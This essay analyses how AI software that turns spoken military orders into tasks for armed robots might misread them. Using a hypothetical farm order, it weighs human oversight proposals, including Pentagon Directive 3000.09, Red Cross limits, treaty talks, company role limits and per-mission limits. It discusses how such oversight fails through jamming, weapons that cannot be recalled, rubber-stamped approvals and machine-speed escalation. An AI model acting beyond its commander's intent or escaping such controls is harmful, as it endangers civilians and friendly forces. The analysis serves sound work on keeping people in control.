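Suppose the robot at the farm has misread "stop" as permission to shoot, and the first sign is its gun turning towards a truck. The commander needs three seconds to notice, four to realise that the robot isn't just tracking the truck, two to decide and one to send the command. If the robot fires after six seconds, her command arrives four seconds late. A faster link could save her one second at most. Seeing the robot's task early would help her much more than reacting quickly. If her screen had shown "may fire on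 vehicles" when she gave the order, she would have had until the first truck left to correct the mistake, which might be hours.

A few seconds can be enough to stop a mistaken strike. Scharre describes how the crew of an American F-15E steered a guided weapon towards a suspected Serbian radar in Kosovo on 17 April 1999. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture from the weapon's camera became clearer and showed what looked like a church steeple. Nine seconds later, with three left, the officer steering the weapon decided to put it down in an empty field. A later review of the video found a church and no identifiable radar. The officer had a working link, direct control and only one weapon to watch. A commander with 20 video feeds might have used up those nine seconds before looking at the right one.

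In another case, people noticed the problem almost at once but couldn't stop the machine. Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026) quotes an account from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* of a test in June 2025. A support vessel was towing a drone boat out to sea when an operator on the dock accidentally sent a message that unlocked the drone's autonomous mode. The software required the drone to keep 80 metres from all other objects, including the vessel towing it. The drone sped off and capsized the support vessel, whose captain had no way to take control of the drone. Another captain put his own vessel between the drone and the man in the water. The rescue came three minutes after the drone first moved.

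The software followed its rule, so it hadn't misread an order. But a machine that had misread one would be just as hard to stop if the nearest person had no way to command it. The boats later got a more prominent display of their mode and a physical button to block accidental commands.

Trouble with one machine can also draw attention away from another. Reuters reported in August 2025 that a drone boat stalled during a Navy test the previous month. While officials tried to fix a software glitch, a second drone boat hit the stalled boat and vaulted over its deck.

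Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, argue that every anomaly should produce a signal early and clear enough to allow "response before consequence". This would help with a jammed gun or a faulty sensor, but a misread order may cause no anomaly that the software can detect. A robot that has misread an order as permission to shoot is working normally when it aims at a truck. The commander will get no alert unless another check has found the error.

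### Jamming and weapons that nobody can recall

Jamming may weaken the commander's link without cutting it. TechRadar's *The Pentagon wants swarms of voice-controlled AI drones* names limited bandwidth as one difficulty in coordinating dozens or hundreds of drones under jamming. A stop command needs much less data than video, so a commander with a weak link might still be able to halt the robot but not see that she should.

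In the model, losing the link prevents the commander from correcting any misreadings after the vehicles set off. Suppose she normally catches 70% of misreadings, 50% before the vehicles set off and 20% during the action. If the link is down for the whole period, the share she catches, d, falls to 50%, and the average number of uncorrected misreadings in 200 orders rises from 1.2 to 2.

What happens next depends on how designers have told the machine to behave without a link. Scharre describes three settings.

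| Setting | What the machine may attack without a link | Effect on a misread order |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe | Only targets that a person has already authorised | It can still attack the wrong building if a person authorised it |
| Fail-dangerous | Authorised targets, plus attackers in limited self-defence | It may also mistake an approaching truck for an attack |
| Fail-deadly | New targets that it chooses itself | It can keep choosing targets that fit the wrong task |

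The fail-safe setting would help with the farm order, because "any truck that leaves" doesn't identify a particular target. A robot that had taken "stop" to mean "shoot" would still have to hold fire without a communications link. The setting wouldn't help if the commander thought she was approving a strike on a building at the northern farm but the software had recorded the southern farm.

If a robot holds fire when it loses contact, an enemy could protect its trucks just by jamming it. Scharre accepts that a fail-deadly setting may sometimes involve less overall risk to friendly forces. But he also points out that people can keep some control even when the robot loses contact with headquarters. Capable armies will have jam-resistant links, and although their range and bandwidth are limited, a person in a nearby vehicle could still use one to approve each attack.

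If operators cannot recall a weapon, their last useful check comes before launch. HARM, an American missile that homes in on radars, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a known or likely target. The Harpy can search a wide area for radars for more than two and a half hours, and its operators may be unable to recall it. If they discover after ten minutes that they have sent it to the wrong area, it may keep flying for more than two hours without any way for them to correct the mistake.

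### Damage before anyone can intervene

The chance of failure is only part of the danger. Scharre's main argument is that an autonomous weapon is riskier than a similar one that waits for approval, because it can do more damage before a person intervenes. The amount depends on what the weapon carries, how fast and how far it can attack, and how long people take to stop it. A simplified version of his argument, for identical machines with the same fault, is

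most attacks possible = number of machines × the smaller of (ammunition per machine, attacks per minute × minutes until stopped)

A robot that carries eight rounds and can attack once a minute could make three wrong attacks if its commander stops it after three minutes, or eight if she never does. Twenty robots with the same wrong task could make 60 wrong attacks in the first case and 160 in the second.

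To show why approval matters, Scharre compares weapons that could use the same faulty sensor to find radars. A Harpy would hit at most one wrong target, because it destroys itself in the attack. A drone that carries several missiles and chooses its own targets could keep attacking wrong ones until it ran out of missiles. If an operator had to approve each shot, they could refuse the second after seeing what the first had hit. Scharre compares the operator to a circuit breaker, because requiring approval each time can keep one failure from leading to another. He acknowledges that Patriot crews made fatal mistakes in 2003, but argues that they kept two separate accidents from becoming many more.

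This argument is weaker for misread orders than for faulty sensors. A commander who approves a strike on the wrong farm because she believes it is the right one has no reason to refuse a second strike. Requiring her approval each time limits the damage only if she learns what the first strike hit before she has to decide again.

### How fast machines could escalate a conflict

If a robot misreads an order and attacks another armed force, that force may respond. Scharre worries that autonomous drones patrolling during a crisis might attack a legitimate military target when their commanders wanted no attack. This could happen if a commander said "stop anything that crosses the line," meaning only that the drones should block its way, and the drones misread this as an order to attack.

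Suppose each attack provokes k further attacks on average. If k is less than 1, the total number of attacks is

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − k)

If each attack provokes k further attacks on average, one mistaken attack leads to two attacks in total when k is 0.5 and ten when k is 0.9. If k is 1 or more, the total has no limit, and the exchange continues until someone intervenes or the weapons run out. The faster the machines respond, the more attacks they make before anyone can intervene. If leaders need ten minutes to contact each other and machines reply every five seconds, there is time for 120 rounds of attacks.

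Scharre compares this to the stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10% of its value in minutes. An automated program made sales in 20 minutes that would normally have taken several hours, and other trading programs reacted to it. Researchers still dispute the causes, but several analyses found that automated trading at least made the crash worse. Exchanges now halt trading when prices fall too fast, but no outside authority can pause a war in the same way. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) calls the military version a "flash war", and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes the same comparison.

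The analogy shows that automated systems can react to each other faster than people can follow, but it can't provide a value for k in a war. Armies can lower k by requiring a person to approve any return fire. Scharre writes that the day after the Patriot shot down the Tornado, an American F-16 pilot destroyed a Patriot radar that had locked onto his aircraft. Nobody died, and the exchange went no further.

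Slower decisions can also give people time to doubt a warning. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, expected a real first strike to involve more missiles, so he reported a malfunction. He was right, because the satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as launches. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) warns that faster weapons could deprive leaders of time to think, but also suggests that better awareness of an enemy's actions could give them more.

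### Could machines still be safer than people?

None of this shows that machines are more dangerous than soldiers, who also misread orders. Scharre concedes that an autonomous weapon may fail less often than one under human control. Suppose 20 sergeants each misread 4% of orders, independently of each other, while one orchestrator that interprets orders for 20 robots misreads 2%. On average, 0.8 sergeants and 0.4 robots will do the wrong thing for each order. But all 20 robots will be wrong together on one order in 50, which will practically never happen with the sergeants.

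The robots are safer if the harm from each mistake adds up, but the sergeants may be safer if 20 simultaneous mistakes are far more than 20 times as bad as one, for instance because they start a war. The first assumption seems more reasonable for a platoon at a farm, though the second may be more reasonable for armed patrols on a tense border.

Commanders can also limit the worst outcomes without improving the software. They can give each robot only a few rounds, keep the ability to recall it, or set limits on area and duration. They can send one vehicle ahead of the rest. If watching it lets the commander catch half of the misreadings that passed her first check, the average number of wrongly tasked machines falls from 24 to 12.6. Sending one ahead causes a delay, though, and may warn the enemy. Once an army finds a software fault, it can correct every copy, which is much harder to do with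 a habit shared by thousands of sergeants.

### Which numbers are known

Nobody has measured p and d together for spoken military orders.

| Value | Closest measurement | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Number of orders, n | No published combat count | Everything |
| Share misread, p | Error rates from under 1% to about 16% in laboratory tests | Simple commands to office and delivery robots |
| Share caught, d | Air traffic controllers corrected 60% of read-back errors in some studies and 8% in another | Controllers were checking pilots, not machines |
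| Machines per order | An army can choose it | Its effect on d |
| Similarity of errors | Kim and colleagues' 60% | Exam questions, not orders |
| Time to intervene | Single cases, such as nine seconds in Kosovo | How much it varies |

The figures for controllers come from a review of earlier research in *Read Back Error Detection using Automatic Speech Recognition* (Chen, Kopald and colleagues, 2017). In studies from the 1990s, pilots read back at most 1% of instructions wrongly, and controllers failed to correct 40% of those errors. A later study of controllers who handle traffic around airports found that pilots made errors in 6% of cases and that controllers missed 92% of them. In the model, the rates from the 1990s give at most 0.8 missed errors in 200 instructions, while those from the later study give 11. Different methods may explain much of the gap, so even a well-studied human task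 doesn't provide a reliable value for d.

The value of p also varies from order to order. Studies summarised in a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) found that pilots made more read-back errors as controllers' messages grew more complex. An order with several conditions may also be harder for an orchestrator to interpret correctly.

The model also leaves out the share of unnoticed misreadings that cause harm. In aviation, Chen and colleagues estimate one runway incursion (an aircraft on a runway without permission) for every 163,000 read-back errors that controllers miss. The share is this small partly because some pilots misspeak but still do the right thing. A robot that has misread "stop" as permission to shoot has no separate, correct understanding to act on. If one unnoticed misreading in ten caused harm, the original values of p and d would produce one harmful misreading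 in about 1,700 orders. At the aviation rate, they would produce one in 27 million.

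## Oversight rules proposed for military autonomy

Governments, the Red Cross, researchers and AI companies have proposed many rules for keeping people in charge of military machines. Most of these rules concern who decides to use force, but a person can make that decision carefully even when the machine has misunderstood an order.

The farm order can show which rules would help, since a rule may catch some mistakes and miss others. Suppose the commander wants the robot to block trucks at the northern farm until dusk, let ambulances through and hold its fire. The software instead derives the task of shooting at any truck that leaves the southern farm, with no end time and no exception for ambulances. It has got the place, the force, the duration and the exceptions wrong.

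### The Pentagon's directive

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, dates to November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. Garamone (2023) reports in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* that a January 2023 revision left its core unchanged.

The directive requires designers to build weapons so that the people using them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In an August 2018 white paper, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term because the right level differs between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of a single weapon. For example, a ship's crew under missile attack has less time than a platoon watching a farm, so one fixed rule wouldn't suit both. People can exercise this judgment by deciding beforehand how, when, where and why to use the weapon, without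 having to approve each shot.

Even officers who work on the subject misunderstand the policy. In February 2021, Colonel Marc Pelini of the Pentagon's counter-drone office said that it required a human to authorise engagements, and CSIS replied that he was "simply wrong". The belief has lasted, and in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official cites the directive to support the claim that a human operator has always been in the loop.

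The platoon commander exercised judgment when she thought about the road and the people who use it, and decided on a roadblock. But the software derived a different task, which she never considered. The directive's phrase describes how much judgment people exercise, so an army could satisfy it while the robot prepares to shoot. Allied standards have the same gap. The Cove, an Australian Army website, lists Britain's as "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's as "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

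The directive's testing rules are the part most relevant to misread orders, because they refer to what the commander meant. The Pentagon has to test whether a weapon completes its attacks within a period and area "consistent with commander and operator intentions". A weapon that can't do so must stop or ask the operator for more input. But the robot has only its software's version of what the commander meant. If that version is wrong and the robot can still carry it out, it will neither stop nor ask. Evaluators could expose the mistake in a trial by having the commander write down her intention first, but in battle there is usually no such record.

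Autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before armed forces receive them. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review in cases of urgent military need. Reviewers can reject an orchestrator that misreads too many orders, or require a display that shows the place and the permitted force, but they can't catch a particular misread order.

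Soldiers can check that a robot has understood a spoken order only if the senior review of the weapon covers the orchestrator. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* applies to autonomous weapons made by modifying non-autonomous ones. An army that added an orchestrator to a remote-controlled robot would therefore need approval if the robot could then choose and attack targets by itself. If the robot waited for the commander to select each target, it would count as semi-autonomous and wouldn't need the senior review, although a misread order could still lead the commander to select the wrong target. The directive doesn't cover unarmed drones.

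Software updates are another difficulty. A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms have changed so much that the original approval no longer covers them. But an updated language model might interpret "stop" differently even if its developers consider the update minor, and someone would have to notice this to know that the update was substantial.

Outsiders have little evidence of how well the review works. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons they had reviewed or would review. Congress has since required annual reports on approvals and deployments, and notice of any waiver.

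Finally, the directive requires training that helps operators understand a weapon's capabilities and limits in realistic conditions. With this training, operators can prevent misread orders as well as catch them. A commander who has seen her software confuse "stop" with "shoot" will learn to say "block the road and hold fire". But an update may change which words the software confuses, so someone would need to keep watching for errors and report them to her.

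A congressional audit published in October 2026 raises doubts about whether this will happen. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that auditors surveyed officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three of the ten didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment. The sample is small, and the guidelines come from a separate memo, not the directive. But the Pentagon office that helps teach the guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February.

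### The revision ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump told the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and to review it every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon had issued the new version by December, so the 2023 text is still the one to assess.

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to the defense secretary a week after the order. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that he credited the existing directive with ensuring that weapons operate within a limited area and that people can stop them. He warned that weaker safeguards would risk friendly fire and civilian harm. Gallego (2026) also asked how the Pentagon would keep adversaries from manipulating weapons to cause such harm. Such manipulation would include feeding the weapons false orders.

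Michael Horowitz, who helped write the 2023 version and ran the aircraft-identification experiment with Kahn, was less worried. He told Breaking Defense that Trump's memorandum contained more continuity than change, and told NOTUS that he trusted the armed forces to put reliability first. Soldiers have strong reasons to reject a weapon that might shoot them, but they can do so only if they discover the fault before they have to rely on the weapon.

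The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) calls for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines reliability as the ability to perform "as required, without failure, under given conditions". In the case of the farm order, the robot does exactly what its task record requires and nothing that the commander requires, so whether it counts as reliable depends on whose requirements apply. Controllability means the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. That would help the commander if she could see the task while there was still time to change it.

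*Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV, reports that targeting doctrine revised in April describes future systems in which AI starts actions and humans monitor them. Humans currently start the actions. A Pentagon official replied that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously. If practice followed the doctrine, the last check on a misread order would come during the action instead of before it, and the commander might have only seconds to make it.

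According to NOTUS, the US Senate's version of the annual defence bill would prohibit using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but doesn't define those levels. The bill would also require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons. Those reports could produce the first official count of misread orders if investigators record what each commander meant.

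### The treaty negotiations

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus.

The convention's expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026). The report lists elements for a future agreement but does not settle the agreement's legal form. A 2025 draft of the group's text called for human judgement and control suited to the context, and for limits on a weapon's targets and on the area, duration and scale of its use.

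The Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what came next, and ended early on 21 November. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that states gave the experts two years to develop an agreement and recommend whether it should be binding. The states didn't agree to negotiate a binding treaty, which the UN secretary-general had wanted concluded by the end of 2026.

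According to LB.ua, a Ukrainian news site relaying the Guardian and the Associated Press, more than 100 states had supported a treaty, and Ukraine was among those that supported or would accept a new protocol. The Red Cross says 163 states backed a UN committee resolution in October, but it describes the resolution as a call to negotiate "an instrument", which may or may not be binding. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules, according to the Greek site InfoCom, which adds that some formal sessions were cancelled because Russia objected to the procedure.

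Supporters argue that states should act before armies come to depend on these weapons. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaign groups warn that development and deployment are expanding while talks stall. They want negotiations with a one-year deadline because some states have used the consensus rule to block progress.

Opponents can reply that autonomous weapons already come under the laws of war, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out. American policy documents suggest another argument, although they don't address the treaty directly. The White House memorandum accuses rivals of using autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight, and the revised targeting doctrine suggests that faster wars may require fully autonomous systems. A state could therefore be at a disadvantage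 if it kept to a treaty its enemies ignored. This objection is weaker against rules that also protect a state's own troops from its own robots.

A treaty would help with the farm order only if its definitions covered the robot. The talks concern autonomous weapons, so a treaty would cover a robot that shot at trucks by itself. Because the legal category depends on who acts last, it might not cover one that showed the commander a truck at the southern farm and waited for her approval, even if the software had misread her order in the same way much earlier.

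### The Red Cross's bans and limits

The Red Cross wants a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons with unpredictable effects and those that directly target people, and restrict the rest. Since 2021, it has proposed limits on the types of target, the area, the duration and scale of use, and the setting. For example, a weapon might be allowed to attack only objects that are military by nature, and only where no civilians are present. People would also have to be able to supervise it and switch it off.

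The argument for these limits is that a commander has to foresee the effects of an attack to judge whether it is lawful. She can't foresee them if the weapon might strike anything resembling a truck, at any time, anywhere in the district.

The limits would considerably reduce the danger from this misread order, although they weren't designed to catch such errors. The robot couldn't fire on "any truck" at either farm, because a truck isn't military by nature. A ban on autonomous attacks near civilians would probably rule out an attack at the farm as well. Even if nobody noticed that the software had misread "stop", the robot couldn't act on that reading. A limit on duration would also end the task eventually, even though the order had no end time.

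The other two mistakes could still happen. An area limit would catch the choice of the wrong farm only if somebody had set the area separately. If the software sets the area around the farm it has chosen, the wrong farm will be inside the limit. Limits on attacks also would not make the robot let ambulances through its roadblock.

It isn't clear how a ban on unpredictable weapons would apply to software that takes orders in ordinary language. A robot that always carries out its recorded task is predictable from the task record, but it may not be predictable from the commander's words, because a language model can derive different tasks from the same sentence in different contexts. States that wanted the ban to cover misread orders would have to specify that a weapon must be predictable from the commander's words.

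Letting robots fire on their own only at objects that are military by nature would put armies at a disadvantage in some cases. Insurgents often mount machine guns on ordinary trucks, and a robot under this rule might have to wait for a person's approval before firing at one. The commander could still authorise the shot, but she would need a working link to the robot and enough time.

### Keeping language out of dangerous tasks

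Freestone bases his recommendations on how serious a mistake would be. He accepts language models for low-stakes jobs such as summarising, searching and translating, but recommends against using them for tasks involving "high levels of trust or autonomous decision-making". He would keep AI that takes orders in ordinary language out of battlefield decisions, and would require a person to approve any action with effects outside the software.

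A mistaken attack is more serious than a mistake in a summary that the reader can compare with the original, because nobody can undo the attack. Freestone would apply his rule even to a model that understood orders as reliably as people do.

An army that followed this advice wouldn't let the commander speak the farm order to an armed robot. She could tell a soldier to drive it, or choose "block road" from a menu and tap the northern farm on a map. The language model couldn't make any of the four mistakes because it wouldn't be involved. The soldier might still misunderstand her, but his mistake would affect only one robot.

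The rule is harder to apply if an army exempts spoken orders when the stakes are low. The stakes of the farm order depend on what "stop" means. If it means parking across a road, a mistake will mostly cause delay, but if it means opening fire, a mistake can kill. Software that mistook a dangerous order for a low-stakes one would let it through without the extra checks. An army therefore has to judge the stakes by what the machine can do, not by the software's interpretation of the order. Any order to an armed robot would then count as high-stakes, even if it sounded harmless.

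The stakes can also change after the order. Two unarmed drones watching the wrong farm become dangerous if someone uses their video to choose a target for artillery.

Sign-off would catch the misread farm order if the screen showed the southern farm and the permission to fire, and if the commander read it. But the number of requests could make a careful check unlikely. If every change of course counts as an external action, 20 vehicles that each change course ten times an hour will produce 200 requests an hour, or one every 18 seconds, which is too fast for anyone to check a task properly. Prompt Media reports the concern that operators may come to validate recommendations automatically, without real control over the decision. The claims about 20-second checks in Gaza and the experiments on automation bias both give this concern some support.

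Freestone could answer that movement and force needn't require the same sign-off. An army could let vehicles move within an agreed area and require the commander's approval only for actions she couldn't reverse. She would then check fewer, more important requests.

An army might also lose less by giving up spoken orders than their supporters suggest. Commanders in DARPA's OFFSET exercises supervised more than 100 vehicles mainly with handheld controllers, so an army can use large swarms without spoken orders. It would lose some speed, though, and a soldier holding a controller can't easily hold a rifle.

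### Restricting the model to translation

Some AI companies have tried to limit what their models do in military systems. In the Pentagon's orchestrator competition, OpenAI's technology would reportedly be used only to translate spoken commands. Anthropic's unsuccessful bid reportedly excluded autonomous targeting and would have let people monitor and stop the system.

Limiting a model to translating orders into tasks has several advantages. Evaluators can test it by comparing each order with the task it produces, and conventional software, which is easier to inspect, can control the vehicles and weapons. A model that receives only the commander's words also can't read an instruction that an enemy has painted on a truck.

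But the software turned "stop" into gunfire during translation. The model wrote a task that made every truck leaving the southern farm a target, so it didn't need to choose any particular truck. The rest of the system carried out that task correctly. All four mistakes can happen even when the language model only translates.

Similarly, Captain Nolan had no authority to choose the cavalry's target at Balaclava, but his answer about the guns helped send the Light Brigade the wrong way.

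The narrow role can make some misreadings more likely. A model kept away from video, maps and briefings is safer from hidden instructions, but it also has no record of which farm the platoon discussed that morning. Designers could give it a little trusted context, such as the day's written orders, and keep it away from anything an enemy can write on.

The commands a model can produce matter more than whether its job is called translation. If its list of commands includes "observe", "block" and "report" but no command to fire, it can't turn "stop" into gunfire, however badly it misreads the order. Anthropic's exclusion of autonomous targeting might have prevented that error too, if it also kept the model from passing on an order to attack. The Pentagon might not have accepted a list without a command to fire, since the last stages of its competition reportedly include attacks.

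Anthropic's provision for monitoring and stopping the system would help with mistakes that become visible early. The commander could see on a map that the robot was driving to the southern farm and stop it on the way. She would get no such warning if the robot had misunderstood its permission to fire, because a robot that will shoot looks the same as one that won't until its gun moves.

Rules written for weapons might also overlook the software that translates spoken orders. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right, but it doesn't list translating orders among those functions. If regulators adopted this definition without adding translation, the model that interprets "stop" could avoid the review required for everything that acts on its output.

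Companies may be unable to enforce limits on their software's role once the armed forces have it. The White House memorandum requires the government to ensure that no company can disable a system that troops depend on. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* notes that a company couldn't withdraw its model even if it had safety concerns about how the armed forces were using it. The article connects this clause to a dispute in which the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic as a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.

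The government has a reasonable argument that soldiers shouldn't lose their software mid-battle because a supplier objects to the mission, and that commanders, not companies, answer for what their forces do. The clause also forbids suppliers to make material changes without the government's knowledge and approval, which gives the Pentagon a chance to test whether an update has changed how the software interprets "stop". But under the clause, a role limit will last only if it is built into the army's own system, for example as a fixed list of commands.

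### Limits on each mission

An army can also limit what a machine may do on a particular mission, whatever task the software derives from an order. The commander sets the area in which the robot may use force and the time when that permission ends, authorizes its weapons separately, and decides beforehand what it should do if the communications link fails. The Pentagon's directive already requires tests of whether weapons stay within a set time and area, and the Red Cross wants similar limits in law.

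If the commander draws a box around the northern farm with her finger and the software chooses the southern farm, outside it, a simple program can detect the conflict, reject the task and ask her which farm she means. The box is a second, independent statement of what she wants, so it can reveal a mistake nobody had noticed. This doesn't work if she describes the box aloud, because the same language model could then misread both the order and the box.

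A box that covers both farms won't catch the mistake, but if the box fits tightly around one farmyard, the robot can't follow a truck that drives round the roadblock. The commander will then have to redraw the box while the truck gets away.

An expiry time limits how long a misread order can do damage. If a truck leaves the southern farm every half hour, a robot whose permission to fire has no end time could shoot at 24 of them in 12 hours, given enough ammunition. With a two-hour limit, it could shoot at four. The commander can renew the permission, but doing so every hour for ten robots, at 20 seconds each, would take about 6% of her time, and she might start renewing it without looking.

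Separate approval for weapons guards against the most dangerous mistake, in which the software misunderstands an order and enters "fire" in the task record. The robot still can't shoot, because its weapons stay locked unless the commander operates a physical switch. If she has no reason to expect shooting, she can also tell from a request to unlock them that something is wrong.

The standby setting on the Patriot launchers in April 2003 was a lock of this kind, and an officer took the launchers off standby without realising that they would fire. A lock therefore needs a label saying what will happen when someone opens it, such as "robot will fire on trucks leaving the southern farm".

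The commander could tell the robot to hold fire and stay where it is if it loses its link. The directive's rule supports this, because a weapon that can't keep to its commander's intentions must stop or ask for input, and a robot without a link can't ask. An army might accept the risk that jamming would disarm the robot at a farm, but not the risk that it would disarm a system defending a base against missiles.

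Limits of this kind can stop a machine from doing too much, but they don't ensure that it does the task it was given. If the software mistakes "stop" for "spot", the drones will film the trucks as they get away, while staying inside the box, meeting the deadline and keeping every weapon locked. Catching that mistake requires a back brief or some other check of the task itself.

| Proposal | What the human must know | When the human acts | What still fails | Military cost |
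|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | How the weapon behaves and where it is unreliable | During review and training, and when giving the order | An approved system that misreads a particular order | Time for testing and review |
| Red Cross limits in a treaty | Which targets and settings the rules allow | Before the attack, with supervision during it | The wrong farm, if the software sets the area; missing exceptions | No autonomous fire on ordinary trucks; rivals may not comply |
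| Freestone's limits by stakes | What the machine could do at worst, and what each request means | Before every external action | Approval without checking; misunderstandings between people | Slower orders, and hands occupied by controls |
| Company limits by role | Which commands the model can produce | While monitoring the system | The translation itself | Small, unless the limits exclude attack commands |
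| Limits on each mission | The right place, time and level of force | Before the vehicles set off | Mistakes inside the limits, and machines that do too little | Less freedom to pursue; jamming can stop the robot |

### Approval can become a formality

The proposals differ most in how much they rely on the commander's attention at a particular moment. A sign-off works only if she checks the request properly when it arrives, even if it is the fiftieth that day. She can draw a box before the mission, when she has more time, and the software enforces it even if she is later killed, tired or distracted.

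An extra term in the earlier model, where p is the share of orders misread and d the share of those caught in time, shows why this matters. Let q be the share of misread orders that the machine could carry out without breaking the mission's limits. If her attention and the limits work independently, then

share of orders misread, missed and still possible = p × q × (1 − d)

With the earlier invented values of 2% for p and 70% for d, an attentive commander lets through an average of 1.2 misread orders in 200 when there are no limits. If limits block three quarters of misread orders (q = 25%), the average falls to 0.3. If a heavy workload then reduces d to 40%, the average rises to 0.6, which is still half the average for the attentive commander without limits.

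The real gain could be smaller, because the limits and the commander may catch the same mistakes. She would probably notice the wrong farm on the map, so a box would add little if most misread orders were of that kind. Limits help most with mistakes that are hard to see beforehand, such as a permission to fire that the map doesn't show.

They also depend on someone setting them correctly. If the commander herself confuses the two farms, she will draw the box around the wrong one, and the software will enforce that box. A second person who heard the briefing could check a few boxes before the mission much more easily than hundreds of requests during it.

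Commanders will also want to loosen the limits during battle. When a truck drives round the roadblock and leaves the permitted area, the commander will have to decide quickly whether to extend the area or unlock the weapons. An army could let her tighten any limit by voice but require a physical control to loosen one. A misheard order might then hold the robot back when she wanted it to act, but it couldn't give the robot more freedom than she had set by hand.
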